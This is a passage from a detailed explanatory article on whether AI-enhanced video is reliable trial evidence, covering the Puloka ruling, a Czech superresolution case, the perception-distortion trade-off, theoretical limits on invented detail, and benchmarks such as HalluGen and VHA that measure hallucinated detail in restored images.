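McCullough found that analysts could not reproduce the enhancement. Anyone can buy Topaz, and running the same version on the same file with the same model and settings should produce identical or nearly identical frames, unless the model draws fresh random numbers each time. But according to Resch, Racherbaeumer could not supply logs or project files showing what he had done. Even with those, an analyst could only have rerun the program. Topaz does not publish its method, so nobody could write a second program to check the first. A bicubic enlargement can be checked this way because Photoshop, Premiere and specialist forensic tools can all perform one. Fredericks cited SWGDE's warning on this point.

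Better records would have let the opposing expert reproduce the enhancement, but they would not have solved the more serious problem of whether it was accurate. If a dark smudge in a man's hand is really a phone and the model draws a pistol, an expert who reruns the model with the same settings will get the same pistol. Rerunning the software therefore cannot measure fidelity, which is how close a restored image is to the undegraded original.

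Some randomness can be useful. If a model produces 100 versions of the frame from different random numbers, and 60 show a pistol and 40 show a phone, the viewer learns that the object is uncertain. An examiner who fixes the random numbers gets only one version and never sees the disagreement. Even if all 100 versions showed a pistol, the object might still be a phone, because a model trained on many pistols and few phones might produce a pistol every time.

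### Fifteen matters and no case names

At least one vendor offers repeatability as the answer to *Puloka*. HackerNoon's *When AI Enhancement Becomes Evidence* contrasts generative software with "deterministic" AI enhancement from Predictive AI, or Predictive Equations. Deterministic means that the same input always gives the same output. The article claims that this approach recovers structure already present in the recording, that independent analysts got identical results with it, and that courts have not rejected it in "roughly fifteen" matters. It also says that the analysis contributed to the early release of more than one defendant in one unnamed case.

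No identifiable court record supports this. The article gives no case name, court, docket number or date for any of the fifteen. The total also mixes court matters with public and private investigations, some of which may never have reached a judge. By the article's own account, nobody presented the enhanced images as a replacement for the original footage, which remained the evidence in each case. A judge may therefore never have had to decide whether the enhanced version was admissible, so the lack of a rejection does not show that a court approved the method.

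The technical claim has the same gap. Identical results from independent analysts show that the software is repeatable, but a generative model with fixed random numbers can be repeatable too. It would be more useful to ask the vendor whether any part of its software learned from other people's images. Its marketing suggests that some of it may have. Product Hunt's *Predictive Equations* advertises that the tool "restores missing features", and if a feature really is missing from the recording, the software must get it from somewhere else. A HackerNoon piece promotes this kind of enhancement as "supervised visual reconstruction" using models. In machine learning, "supervised" usually means trained on examples with known answers, although the writer may have meant human supervision. Neither description rules out invented detail. The company could answer the question by publishing its method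 and tests against undegraded originals.

### A machete or a stick

A Czech case involved a stronger claim to recover detail from the recording. On 7 August 2011, five men with machetes and sticks attacked guests at a pub in Nový Bor and seriously injured three people. The men who used machetes faced charges of attempted murder and the rest faced lesser charges, so all the defendants denied having a machete. The pub's four cameras had low resolution, recorded only four frames a second and were not synchronized. The judge would not accept the raw video because it contained no reliable information. *Video superresolution in real forensic cases*, by Flusser, Šroubek and colleagues, describes how their institute in Prague enhanced the video.

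Their method combines several frames of the same scene. It treats each recorded frame as a shrunken, noisy copy of one sharp scene:

gᵢ = Dᵢu + nᵢ

Here u is the sharp scene, gᵢ is the i-th recorded frame, Dᵢ is the shrinking (including any small shift of the view), and nᵢ is noise.

A row of five fine details shows how shifts of less than a pixel between frames help. Suppose the camera averages their brightness values in pairs, and the background has a value of 20. A thin bright blade might be 20, 20, 220, 20, 20, and a wider grey stick might be 20, 20, 120, 120, 20.

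| Object | Frame 1 averages details 1–2 and 3–4 | Frame 2 averages details 2–3 and 4–5 |
|---|---|---|
| Blade | 20, 120 | 120, 20 |
| Stick | 20, 120 | 70, 70 |

The first frame cannot distinguish the two objects. The second can, and no one needs to consult other pictures of machetes.

Real footage is also blurred, so the full method searches for the scene and the blurs that together best reproduce all the frames:

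min over u and {hᵢ} of Σᵢ ‖gᵢ − DHᵢu‖² + R(u) + Q({hᵢ})

The first term measures the mismatch with the recording. Hᵢ applies the unknown blur hᵢ, which also accounts for the shift, and D shrinks the image. R and Q penalize unlikely scenes and blurs.

The defence objected that the processing might introduce artefacts. The experts explained the algorithm in detail and convinced the court that "no artifacts could be present". The court accepted the enhanced video as key evidence, and the two men with machetes received sentences of 17.5 and 16 years.

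The experts' assurance went too far, because R is itself an assumption about what scenes look like, although a much weaker one than those a model learns from millions of photographs. Alignment is probably a bigger worry. At four frames a second, an arm swinging at 5 metres a second moves 1.25 metres between frames, and software that matches the frames badly will put real detail in the wrong place. Still, another expert could check the alignment against the recorded frames, which isn't possible with a secret model's training data.

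Flusser and colleagues want forensic methods to be deterministic, repeatable, clearly explainable and well established among researchers. They expect that Czech courts would most probably reject anything produced by deep learning that relied on outside training data. They have long courtroom experience, but they do not cite a ruling to support this prediction.

### Later rulings

McCullough's order does not bind any other judge, even in his own courthouse. Only an appeals court could have set a rule for Washington. His decision also reflects the evidence he heard, with a film-maker on his first criminal case testifying for one side and one of the field's most experienced witnesses for the other. Another party might do better with a published error rate and a well-prepared expert. Newman (2024), in *Court Excludes AI-Enhanced Videos from Trial Evidence*, reports that leaders of the American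 Bar Association's litigation section supported the ruling but thought courts might accept similar technology as it develops.

In December 2025, Resch knew of no published US decision that approved generatively enhanced video as trial evidence, and none appears to have followed by early December 2026. But published decisions are a poor guide to everyday practice, because a trial judge can admit an exhibit in a sentence, and if nobody appeals, there may be no written opinion. According to CU Boulder (2025), lawyers are submitting AI-enhanced video more often, and some judges allow it while others don't. The United States has no ready database of video exhibits that could be used to count these decisions, and the university's Visual Evidence Lab proposes a federated one.

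The better-known rulings since *Puloka* concern generated or allegedly faked video. In 2025, a California judge dismissed a civil case and sanctioned the plaintiffs over a deepfake of witness testimony. In 2026, an Arizona defendant won a new sentencing after the court had watched an AI likeness of the man he killed.

A 2026 Iowa decision, *State v. Amyda*, matters more for enhanced recordings, even though nobody had shown that the video was altered. A woman received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. She recognized her bedroom, her clothing and the tattoo on the defendant's hand. Police never found the device that recorded it. The defendant argued that AI could have fabricated the video, and his lawyer pointed to well-known deepfakes. *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) explains that the Iowa Supreme Court upheld the conviction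 because the woman's testimony was enough to authenticate the video and the defence had no evidence that anyone had manipulated it.

That rule is reasonable for deepfake claims, since otherwise any defendant could block a genuine recording by mentioning AI. It also makes disclosure important for enhanced video, because a party who doesn't know a clip was enhanced may have nothing specific to object to. In *Puloka* everyone knew about Topaz, so the prosecution could attack the software directly. Without disclosure, a witness can honestly recognize the room and the people in a clip even if a model has redrawn what they are holding. Topaz writes a note into each file's metadata saying that the user processed it with Video AI, but Yang says the note is "super easy to remove".

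## The proof that realistic restoration costs accuracy

The head of Topaz Labs has said that more detail generally means less fidelity, and a theorem comes close to establishing this for all restoration software. *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (Blau and Michaeli, 2017) proves that when a recording has lost information, there is a limit to how accurate and realistic a restoration method can be at once. A method at that limit can become more realistic only by becoming less accurate, and vice versa. The proof makes no assumption about how the software works, so it also covers future models. But it concerns averages over many images, so it does not directly show what to conclude about a single exhibit.

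### Accuracy and realism as separate scores

Blau and Michaeli treat the original scene as an image, X, drawn at random from a distribution, p_X, that describes how common each image is among the scenes cameras record. The camera turns X into a poorer recording, Y. The software receives only Y and produces a restored image, X̂, either by a fixed rule or with some randomness.

Distortion is the average of Δ(X, X̂) over many scenes, where Δ can be any measure of difference that equals zero when the two images are identical, such as the squared error between their pixels. Low distortion means high fidelity. Measuring distortion requires the ground truth.

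Perceptual quality depends on d(p_X, p_X̂), the distance between the distribution of real images and the distribution of restored ones, not on how well a restored image matches the original scene. The distance is zero when the distributions match. Suppose a viewer sees an image that is equally likely to be real or restored and has to say which it is. The best possible viewer is right with probability ½ + ½ d_TV, where d_TV is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1. At 0, the viewer can only guess. According to *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026), many earlier attempts to score realism without a reference image had limited success, and generative models made comparing distributions a natural alternative.

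A program could get a perfect realism score by ignoring the recording and printing random holiday photographs. Its distortion would be terrible.

### One pixel and three ways to guess it

Suppose a recording has wiped out one pixel completely. All anyone knows is that in scenes like this one the pixel is +1 (bright) nine times in ten and −1 (dark) one time in ten. The average of those possibilities is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. Guessing 0.8 every time gives a mean squared error of

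0.9 × (1 − 0.8)² + 0.1 × (−1 − 0.8)² = 0.036 + 0.324 = 0.36

No other guess has a lower error than 0.8. But real pixels in this example are never 0.8, so a viewer who knows that will spot every restored pixel.

To make the image look real, the software can choose bright or dark at random, with the same odds. Out of 100 such pixels, 90 are actually bright and 10 are dark. The software makes a tenth of each group dark, so on average it gets 9 of the bright pixels and 9 of the dark ones wrong, an error rate of 18 per cent. Each wrong value is off by 2, for a squared error of 4, so the average squared error is 0.18 × 4 = 0.72.

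| Method | Output | Mean squared error | Wrong sign | Best viewer spots it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | always 0.8 | 0.36 | 10% | 100% |
| Most likely value | always +1 | 0.40 | 10% | 55% |
| Draw from the odds | +1 or −1 | 0.72 | 18% | 50% |

The drawn picture has the right number of dark pixels, but on average only one in ten of them is dark in the scene.

Always choosing the most likely value is a poor compromise because it can erase rare content. Blau and Michaeli tested this with pictures made of 100 small squares, each holding a handwritten digit or nothing. They added noise, then restored each square to the most likely image in the collection. As the noise grew, more digits came back blank, because blanks made up one eleventh of the collection and each digit image made up only one part in 59,400.

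### The best possible trade

The central definition in the paper is a curve:

P(D) = min d(p_X, p_X̂), subject to E[Δ(X, X̂)] ≤ D

E means the average, and the minimum is over every possible rule for turning Y into X̂. P(D) is therefore the smallest departure from realism that any method can achieve while keeping its distortion at or below D.

Blau and Michaeli proved that this curve never rises as D grows, because a looser limit on distortion still allows every method that the tighter limit allowed. They also proved that the curve is convex, meaning that it never bulges above a straight line between two of its points. If we toss a coin for each image to choose between two methods on the curve, the distortion of the mixture is the average of their distortions. For most common choices of d, the mixture's distance from realism is at most the average of theirs, and the best method at that distortion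 may do better still. Because the curve is convex, gaining a little more accuracy means giving up a lot of realism when a method is already nearly as accurate as possible, and gaining the last bit of realism means giving up a lot of accuracy.

This theorem also allows a flat curve, which would mean no trade-off, but two further theorems address that possibility. If one method is uniquely best for a given distortion measure, its outputs may happen to match real images in one setting, but an arbitrarily small change in the mix of scenes and recordings can break the match. If several methods tie for best, at least one fails to match. So nobody can guarantee realism by designing a better measure of error, though the trade-off tends to be milder for measures that compare the content of images instead of individual pixels.

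All of this assumes that the recording leaves some doubt about the scene. If only one scene could have produced the recording, a perfect method would return that scene, and the result would be both accurate and realistic.

Perfect realism is always possible with at most twice the lowest achievable squared error, an increase of 3 decibels. A method can achieve this by drawing X̂ at random from the scenes that could have produced the recording, in proportion to their probability. Let m be the average of those scenes and v their average squared distance from m. Guessing m gives the lowest achievable error, v. A drawn scene's average squared distance from m is also v, and its deviation from m is unrelated to the true scene's, so the average squared error between the two scenes is v + v. In the pixel example, that is 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72.

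The loss of accuracy can also be much smaller. Suppose a hidden brightness varies around 0 with a variance of 1, and the camera adds noise of the same variance, both following bell curves. The most accurate guess is half the recorded value, with an error of 0.50, but these guesses vary too little to pass for real brightnesses. Multiplying the recorded value by 0.71 instead gives them the right spread and raises the error only to 0.59. The increase is smaller than in the lost-pixel example because the recording still carried a good deal of information about the brightness.

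A formula from 2021, quoted in *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026), gives the whole curve for squared error when realism is measured by the Wasserstein-2 distance, roughly how far one distribution must shift to become the other:

D(P) = D* + (max{P* − P, 0})²

D* is the error of the average guess, P* is that guess's distance from realism, and P is the distance the user will accept. For the lost pixel, D* = 0.36 and P* = 0.6. Going halfway to realism, to P = 0.3, adds only 0.09 to the error, for a total of 0.45. Going the rest of the way adds another 0.27. The halfway method outputs 0.9 or −0.1, which still looks wrong to anyone who knows that real pixels are +1 or −1.

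Blau and Michaeli also compared 16 super-resolution programs, which enlarged standard test photographs four times in each direction. They scored realism with an automatic measure called NIQE and accuracy with six different measures. No program combined high realism with high accuracy on any of the six. The most realistic programs had nearly 1.4 times the root-mean-square error of the most accurate ones, which is about twice the squared error. NIQE is a substitute for human judgement, and a test of 16 programs can't prove that no program could achieve both. The theorem proves that, and the test suggests that the limit already affects real software.

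### How training chooses a point on the curve

Developers rarely set out to invent detail. They choose a number for training to reduce, usually called the loss, and the choice largely determines where a model ends up on the curve. If the loss is squared error and the model outputs c for the lost pixel, the average loss is

0.9(1 − c)² + 0.1(1 + c)² = 1 − 1.6c + c²

This is lowest at c = 0.8, so training moves the model towards that value, just as it led to the flat 128 in the earlier grey-pixel example.

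A generative adversarial network adds a second model, the discriminator, which learns to tell restored images from real ones. The restoring model's loss becomes

ℓ = ℓ_distortion + λ ℓ_adv

The first term measures error against the original. The second is high when the discriminator can pick out the output, and λ sets its weight. An output of 0.8 is easy to pick out, so a large enough λ pushes the model's outputs towards +1 and −1. Blau and Michaeli trained such networks on their noisy digits with λ between 0 and 0.3. As λ rose, the results went from blurry and accurate to sharp and inaccurate.

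Diffusion models reach realism by another route. A developer trains a network to remove noise from photographs, and the finished system starts from pure noise and cleans it up in many small steps, with the recording steering each one. *Flow Straight to Reality* (2026) describes the main approach as drawing from

p(x | y) ∝ p(x) p(y | x)

Here p(x) is how common a scene is, and p(y | x) is how likely that scene was to produce the recording y. For the lost pixel, both values are equally likely to have produced the recording, so p(y | x) makes no difference and the model picks between them at the 90:10 odds in p(x). Even a perfectly trained diffusion model would therefore get 18 per cent of such pixels wrong.

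Some newer systems compute the blurred average first and then shift it towards a realistic image. This can be faster or avoid some unnecessary loss of accuracy, but the result still can't be more accurate than the curve allows for its level of realism. Topaz's models, which range from conservative to creative, probably fall at several points along the curve, but the company hasn't published the measurements that would show where each one lies.

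### At least twice the inherent uncertainty

A large error can be predictable. If a program makes every picture ten grey levels too bright, anyone who knows this can correct it by subtracting ten. In *Looks Too Good To Be True*, Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024) therefore studied how much errors vary rather than how large they are. They work at Verily, Google's life sciences company, and were concerned about restored medical images.

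Their starting point is how much doubt about the scene remains once the recording is known:

U_inherent = N(X | Y) = e^(2h(X|Y)/d) / (2πe)

Here d is the number of pixel values in the image, and h(X|Y) is the entropy of the scene given the recording, which grows as the possible scenes spread out. The formula converts this entropy into entropy power, which for a single bell-curve variable equals its variance. In the noisy brightness example, the entropy power is 0.50.

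They then define the lowest uncertainty that any method can achieve at a given level of realism:

U(P) = min N(X̂ − X | Y), subject to D(X, X̂ | Y) ≤ P

X̂ − X is the restoration error, and D measures how far the restored images are from real ones. D compares the two separately for each recording and then averages the results, unlike the distance in the earlier theorem. Perfect realism, P = 0, requires that a viewer be unable to tell the restored image from a real one even when the blurred recording is beside it. This standard is stricter, and arguably more relevant to a jury that sees both versions.

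The main theorem, with realism measured by a quantity called Rényi divergence of order ½, is

U(P) ≥ η(P) × U_inherent

η(P) = 2e^(2P/d) − √((2e^(2P/d) − 1)² − 1)

The multiplier η is close to 1 when realism doesn't matter and rises to 2 at P = 0, where realism is perfect. A perfectly realistic restoration therefore has at least twice the inherent uncertainty.

The proof relies on the fact that the software knows nothing about the scene beyond the recording. Once Y is fixed, the restored image and the true scene vary independently, and a standard inequality from information theory then gives

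N(X̂ − X | Y) ≥ N(X̂ | Y) + N(X | Y)

The first term is zero for a program that always returns the same blurred average for a given recording. A perfectly realistic program's output has to vary exactly as much as the real scenes do, so the two terms are equal and add up to 2 × U_inherent.

The earlier theorem has "at most twice" and this one has "at least twice" mostly because they use different definitions of realism. Multiplying the recorded brightness by 0.71 satisfies the looser definition with an error of 0.59. It fails the stricter one because the same recorded value always gives the same output, while the real brightnesses behind that value vary. To satisfy the stricter definition, the software must draw its output at random, which raises the error to 1.00, exactly twice 0.50. The lost-pixel example illustrates only the earlier theorem, because entropy power applies to quantities that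 vary continuously.

Cohen and colleagues also conclude that the trade-off gets worse in larger images. With P = 0.1, η is 1.40 for one pixel value and 1.91 for a hundred. But the formula depends only on P divided by d, so the whole increase comes from requiring a closer match per pixel when P stays at 0.1 as the number of pixels grows.

The experiments tested well-known super-resolution programs, including adversarial and diffusion models, on photographs shrunk to a quarter of their width and height. Three automatic measures scored the realism of the results. No program combined high realism with low uncertainty, and among the programs that came closest to doing so, small gains in realism came with large jumps in uncertainty. Diffusion models that filled in missing parts of pictures showed the same pattern. The results are plotted without a table of values. They use an upper estimate of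 uncertainty because entropy is very hard to measure in large images, but a direct estimate on patches of 9 by 9 pixels gave similar trends.

The paper goes a bit too far in treating uncertainty and hallucination as nearly the same thing, because a thousand misplaced blades of grass can add more to the uncertainty than one invented pistol. Counting false objects directly is difficult, partly because experts often disagree about what counts as false, as *HalluGen* (2025) points out.

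### Details that leave no trace

Neither theorem identifies which details are at risk. *The troublesome kernel* (2020), by Gottschling, Antun, Hansen and Adcock, traces the problem to a feature of the recording process. Many recordings roughly follow the equation

y = Ax + e

where x is the scene, A is the blurring and shrinking, and e is noise. The kernel of A is the set of all changes z for which Az = 0. For any such change, A(x + z) = Ax, so the scene with the change and the scene without it produce the same recording.

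If a camera averages blocks of 4 by 4 pixels, raising one pixel by 50 and lowering another in the same block by 50 is a change of this kind. The recording fixes only the sum of the block's 16 values, so 15 of the 16 independent numbers needed to describe the block are in the kernel. This strengthens the complaint in *Puloka* about 16 times as many pixels. For an enlargement of that size, a single frame can fix at most about one in 16 of the independent numbers, and the rest must come from elsewhere.

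Suppose x is an image of a man with empty hands, x + z is the same image with a pistol in his hands, and the recordings of the two differ by less than the noise. If a program restores the pistol from the second recording, it will probably also put a pistol in the hands of the unarmed man, because its input is practically the same. It could avoid this by failing to restore the real pistol, or by reacting to tiny differences in the input, but then a little noise might make the pistol appear or vanish. The version of *The Troublesome Kernel* accepted by SIAM Review, a mathematics journal, proves general forms of this trade-off. Methods that do too well on one image can transfer its details to another, and methods that do too well on several can either transfer details or become unstable. When such failures occur, they are not rare events, and standard training may encourage them.

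More recently, Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026) put limits on the size of invented details in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*. They consider all the realistic scenes that could have produced a given recording, allowing for noise, and measure the distance between the two that differ most. They call a method consistent if running its output back through the recording process reproduces the recording to within the noise. A consistent method with realistic outputs can't invent a detail larger than that distance. If its outputs for the recording also stay close together, it will invent details of up to half that distance for at least one of the possible scenes. These limits hold whether or not the method uses a neural network.

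For the lost pixel, the two possible values are 2 apart, so any method must risk an error of at least 1. Guessing 0, the midpoint, limits the error to 1 but produces a grey that no real pixel has. *Average Kernel Sizes* (Gottschling, Iagaru and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar lower limit for average error, which developers can compute before training.

### What learned patterns can add

The best argument for generative enhancement is that patterns learned from other images are real information. People use such patterns to read bad handwriting, and we don't say they invented the letters. The lost pixel example also supports the argument. Someone who didn't know the odds might guess 0, for a squared error of 1. Knowing the 90:10 split cuts the error to 0.36, and even the crisp random draw has a lower error than the uninformed guess, at 0.72. In medical scanning, neural networks trained on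 large collections have outperformed older methods that didn't use such patterns.

Iagaru and colleagues showed how well this can work by training a network to restore images of handwritten digits that they had blurred and shrunk from 28 by 28 pixels to 12 by 12. They left every 1, 3 and 4 out of the training images, but the network made no visible mistakes on the first 100 test images, which included those digits. Digits are such a constrained kind of image that no two in the collection shrank to the same small picture, so each small picture still held enough information to identify the digit, and the network had learned to use it.

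Then they trained other networks on shrunken images with a little noise, and invented detail appeared. The lower of the two noise levels was about equal to the difference between the most similar pairs of shrunken digits. With more noise, the errors were more frequent and more serious. One network turned a 4 into a clean 9. When they shrank this false 9, added fresh noise to it 50 times and restored each copy, every result was closer to the 9 than to the original 4. All the results fitted the recordings to within the noise, so neither repeating the restoration nor checking the result against the input would have exposed the mistake.

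Learned patterns are therefore most useful when the recording leaves few candidates and the scene resembles the training images. Both conditions can fail in casework. Suppose the model learned its 90:10 odds from daylight street scenes, but the true odds in the car park where the shooting happened are 50:50. Guessing 0.8 then gives a squared error of 1.64, whereas someone with no knowledge of the odds would guess 0 and get an error of 1. In this example, the learned guess helps only if more than 70 per cent of the pixels are actually bright. To check this, an examiner would need to know both the training odds and the true odds, and commercial developers seldom publish the training odds.

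### From good averages to one disputed object

Even a model with exactly the right odds may provide no useful evidence about the object in dispute. Suppose a man held either a phone or a pistol, the recording can't distinguish them, and the chance of a pistol is 10 per cent. A realistic model will draw a pistol 10 per cent of the time, whichever he held, so seeing one in the restored image should not change a juror's mind at all. The model's average error is still well below that of a guess made without the odds.

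If the model draws a phone, the picture reflects that most people in such scenes hold phones. If a lawyer argued this openly, the other side could reply that most people in such scenes are not tried for murder. A sharp picture of a phone introduces the same argument without anyone stating it. Jurors who already assume that phones are more common than pistols may then count that assumption twice.

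Restoration can still help jurors. They may overlook a faint pattern in blurred video that could be enough for software to distinguish a phone from a pistol, and the restored image then helps them use information that the camera did record. But it is hard for them to know whether a particular detail was recorded or invented. A good average score can't tell them, and as *CHEM* (2025) notes, many measures of hallucination describe a whole model without showing which parts of an image are at risk.

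Iagaru and colleagues suggest a test for individual details. The user pastes an alternative into the restored image, such as an empty hand in place of a pistol, and removes any part of the change that would have shown up in the recording. If the altered picture still looks realistic, the recording can't be used to tell which version is right. If it doesn't, the recording supports the original detail.

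They tried this on brain scans made with about an eighth of the usual measurements. Adding a small cyst barely changed the measurements, and the network they tested left it out of its restored scan. A larger mass changed the measurements too much to be hidden. In satellite images, the recording couldn't show whether certain buildings were in good repair, but a group of houses was detectable, and any method consistent with the recording would have to put something similar there.

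The pasting test works only when the recording process is known and linear, which rules out most phone video because it is compressed. A cruder version could still be useful, in which an examiner stages the scene with actors, as the defence could have done in *Puloka*, and compares the raw recordings before running any software. If the recordings of a phone and a pistol differ no more than two takes of the same object, software working from a similar frame can't reliably tell them apart, however sharp its output looks.

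## Two benchmarks that try to measure invented detail

Realistic restoration has to invent some detail, but an examiner also needs to know how much a particular program invents, and where. To measure this, researchers need test images in which someone has already established what is false. *HalluGen* (December 2025) supplies them by planting errors in brain scans. *VHA* (Ryou, Ha and colleagues, 2026) used a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, to compare restored photographs with their originals, and checked the results against the opinions of 200 people. Both teams complained that invented detail barely affects the standard scores for image restoration.

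### How PSNR and SSIM miss a pistol

The peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, converts the mean squared error (MSE) between a restored image and its original into decibels:

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² / MSE)

A higher PSNR is better. Suppose a restored image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels is perfect except for a patch of 20 by 10 pixels, where a phone has become a pistol and each pixel is off by 100 grey levels. The MSE is 200 × 10,000 / 1,000,000 = 2, which gives a PSNR of 45.1 decibels. Another program restores the phone correctly but makes the whole picture five grey levels too bright. Its MSE is 25 and its PSNR is 34.2 decibels, so the harmless error scores much worse than the invented pistol.

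The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows, often 11 by 11 pixels, and averages the results. About 600 of the million windows touch the pistol. Even if all 600 score 0 and the rest score a perfect 1, the average is still 0.9994.

Iagaru and colleagues recommend measuring error only in the region that matters. In the pistol's patch alone, the PSNR drops to 8.1 decibels. Parties to a trial usually know which patch they are arguing about, so this is a practical improvement when there is an original to compare against. It doesn't always work, though. *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (2026) reports that SSIM and two other scores, computed on small regions of medical images, showed no pattern that separated invented detail from sound detail.

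### Planting errors in brain scans

To test a better score for detecting invented detail, researchers need images with the false parts labelled, but to label those parts, they need a reliable way to detect them. Human experts don't easily solve this problem. When two of them marked false patches in 50 images for *HalluGen*, their agreement was 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, below the 0.60 that the paper treats as the minimum acceptable level.

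*HalluGen* avoids this circularity by creating the errors itself, so no one has to label them afterward. It defines a hallucination as a plausible structure that is absent from the ground truth, and distinguishes two types. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the recording, meaning that degrading the restored image again would not reproduce the recording. An extrinsic hallucination is consistent with the recording but still differs from the ground truth.

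The algorithm adapts a diffusion model in which the recording steers each denoising step. It first picks one to three patches, each 16 to 24 pixels wide. For an intrinsic error, it reverses the steering inside the patches. For an extrinsic error, each step is roughly

next picture = denoised picture − λ∇‖y − A(x̂)‖² + γ∇‖m(x̂ − x)‖²

Here y is the recording, A the degradation, x the original and x̂ the current estimate of the finished picture. The mask m is 1 inside the patches and 0 elsewhere, and ∇ gives the direction in which a quantity grows fastest. The λ term keeps the picture close to the recording, while the γ term pushes the patches away from the original. Another term does the same for features computed by a neural network, so that shapes change as well as pixel values. The algorithm stops pushing the patches away in the last ten steps so that the denoiser can smooth the joins.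 The algorithm then checks that the error is of the intended type and tries again if it isn't.

The researchers applied this to 1,450 brain images from healthy adults, degraded to resemble the output of a weak, cheap scanner. They made three restorations of each image, one ordinary, one with intrinsic errors and one with extrinsic errors, or 4,350 in total. Two experts who tried to tell the planted errors from ordinary restorations were right 50.5 per cent of the time. The ordinary restorations also come from a diffusion model, so they may contain unlabelled invented detail.

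The table gives the chance that each method rates an image with invented detail as worse than one without it. Random guessing would score 0.50. For the last column, the researchers hand-labelled 300 outputs from three existing restoration programs.

| Method | Contradicts the recording | Fits the recording | Real outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| SSIM | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
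| SHAFE (ResNet50) | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| SHAFE (DINOv3) | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Detector without ground truth | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

SHAFE is the team's own score. It compares the restored image with the original patch by patch, using features from an existing network such as ResNet50 or DINOv3, and gives the worst patches nearly all the weight. At the usual setting, a patch whose distance from the original is 0.1 larger than another's counts about 22,000 times as much. This deals with the averaging problem, but SHAFE's performance depends heavily on the network. With ResNet50, it does no better than PSNR on real outputs.

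The detector in the bottom row matters most for casework because it needs only the recording and the restored image. Its score of 0.73 on real outputs is well above chance but much too low for a murder trial. The score also has the same circularity problem, since it depends on hand labels of the kind the experts had disagreed about (although these labels covered whole images, which may be easier to judge than patches). The planted errors also arise differently from real ones. *HalluGen* pushes a patch away from the truth, while a restoration program drifts towards whatever was common in its training images. The method struggles to plant errors in smooth areas and can't specify their exact shape. The detector was trained on images of healthy brains, so nobody knows its error rate on recordings of, for example, a car park at night.

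### Putting one question to two images

Ryou and colleagues work with ordinary photographs. They count as hallucination any loss or alteration of what the original shows, and any addition that the original does not support. Their method, VHA, uses the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B to write short questions and answers about each image, original and restored, covering the scene, objects, text, colours, edges and textures. VHA then measures how likely the model is to give each answer when it sees the original and when it sees the restored image.

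Suppose the original shows a man with a phone and the restored image shows him with a pistol. The original produces the question "What is in the man's right hand?", with the answer "phone". If the model gives that answer a probability of 0.90 with the original and 0.05 with the restored image, the pair adds ln(0.90 / 0.05) = 2.89 to the count of lost or altered content. The restored image produces the same question with the answer "pistol". If the probabilities are 0.80 with the restored image and 0.02 with the original, the difference is ln(0.80 / 0.02) = 3.69. VHA subtracts a margin of 0.5 to suppress noise, so 3.19 goes to the count of unsupported additions. VHA also runs each question without any image, and drops pairs whose answers get too little support from the picture they came from.

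The final score is the average for lost content plus the average for additions, and averaging causes the same problem as in PSNR. VHA allows up to 18 questions per image. If the other 17 answers in each set are unaffected, the false pistol produces a total of (2.89 + 3.19) / 18, or 0.34. On one standard test set, six generative programs averaged between 1.02 and 1.44, so an image whose only fault was the pistol would look unusually faithful. VHA makes it possible to read the individual questions, and a lawyer would do better to read those and ignore the total.

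To compare VHA with human opinion, the team shrank 90 photographs to a quarter of their width and height and restored each one with all six programs (StableSR, DiffBIR, SeeSR, OSEDiff, PURE and VOSR). The 200 participants rated the resulting 540 images for hallucination, with about 20 ratings per image. The rank correlation with their average ratings was 0.01 for SSIM, 0.16 for PSNR and 0.62 for VHA. When the same model just rated each image from 1 to 5, the correlation was 0.50. VHA+, a smaller network trained to predict VHA scores, reached 0.66 and took 17 milliseconds per image instead of 101 seconds.

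Agreement with the public is useful for phone makers, but it is a doubtful standard for evidence. An earlier paper, Ren, Goyal and colleagues' *Hallucination Score* (2025), explicitly accepts new texture if a viewer would not notice it as out of place. In court, an error that nobody notices is the worst kind. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) separates visible artefacts, which people can often spot in the output alone, from plausible false details, which its researchers find by comparing the output with the ground truth. A garbled face is a visible artefact and may do little harm, but an invented pistol that looks real is a plausible false detail and may do more.

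VHA also adds lost detail and invented detail together, although a blurred hand misleads a jury much less than an invented weapon. VHA+, which is meant to predict the VHA score, becomes less trustworthy once developers train against it. When Ryou and colleagues tuned VOSR to lower its VHA+ score, that score fell by 31 per cent on the same test set, but its VHA score fell by only 7 per cent.

### Mapping where restorations disagree

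PSNR, SSIM, SHAFE and VHA all need the original, which examiners rarely have. Examiners can instead run a generative program many times with different random numbers and map the disagreement among the results. If 60 of 100 runs give a pixel the value 40 and the other 40 runs give it 200, the standard deviation is 160 × √(0.6 × 0.4), or about 78 grey levels. If every run gives the same value, the standard deviation is zero. *Super-Resolution of Solar Magnetograms via Adaptive Stratified Ensemble Learning with Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) applies a similar idea to sharpening magnetic maps of the Sun. It measures error where a better image is available for comparison and relies on disagreement where one isn't.

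High disagreement is a good reason to distrust a detail, but agreement proves little because a model can repeat the same false object. The map also depends on the program. *Separating Intrinsic Ambiguity from Estimation Uncertainty in Deep Generative Models* (2026) reports that programs with similar restoration quality can differ markedly in how much their outputs vary, so an examiner who wants a reassuring map might get one by switching software.

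### Degrading the output again

In a second check, for consistency, the examiner degrades the restored image as the camera would have and compares the result with the recording. If a recorded pixel is 128 with noise of about 2, and the corresponding two-by-two block in the restored image averages 140, the block is inconsistent with the recording and must be wrong.

A match shows much less, because more than eleven million different blocks average exactly 128 and all of them pass. Developers can also force a match. Subtracting 12 from each pixel in the faulty block brings its average to 128, and correcting every block this way would leave the outline of an invented pistol largely intact. *InfScene-SR* (2026) reports the match for satellite images in decibels. Bicubic enlargement, which adds no detail, scores 42.0, while the program's sharp output scores 20.4. A correction step that enforces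 agreement raises that score to 45.1, so a high score is weak evidence that the added detail is real.

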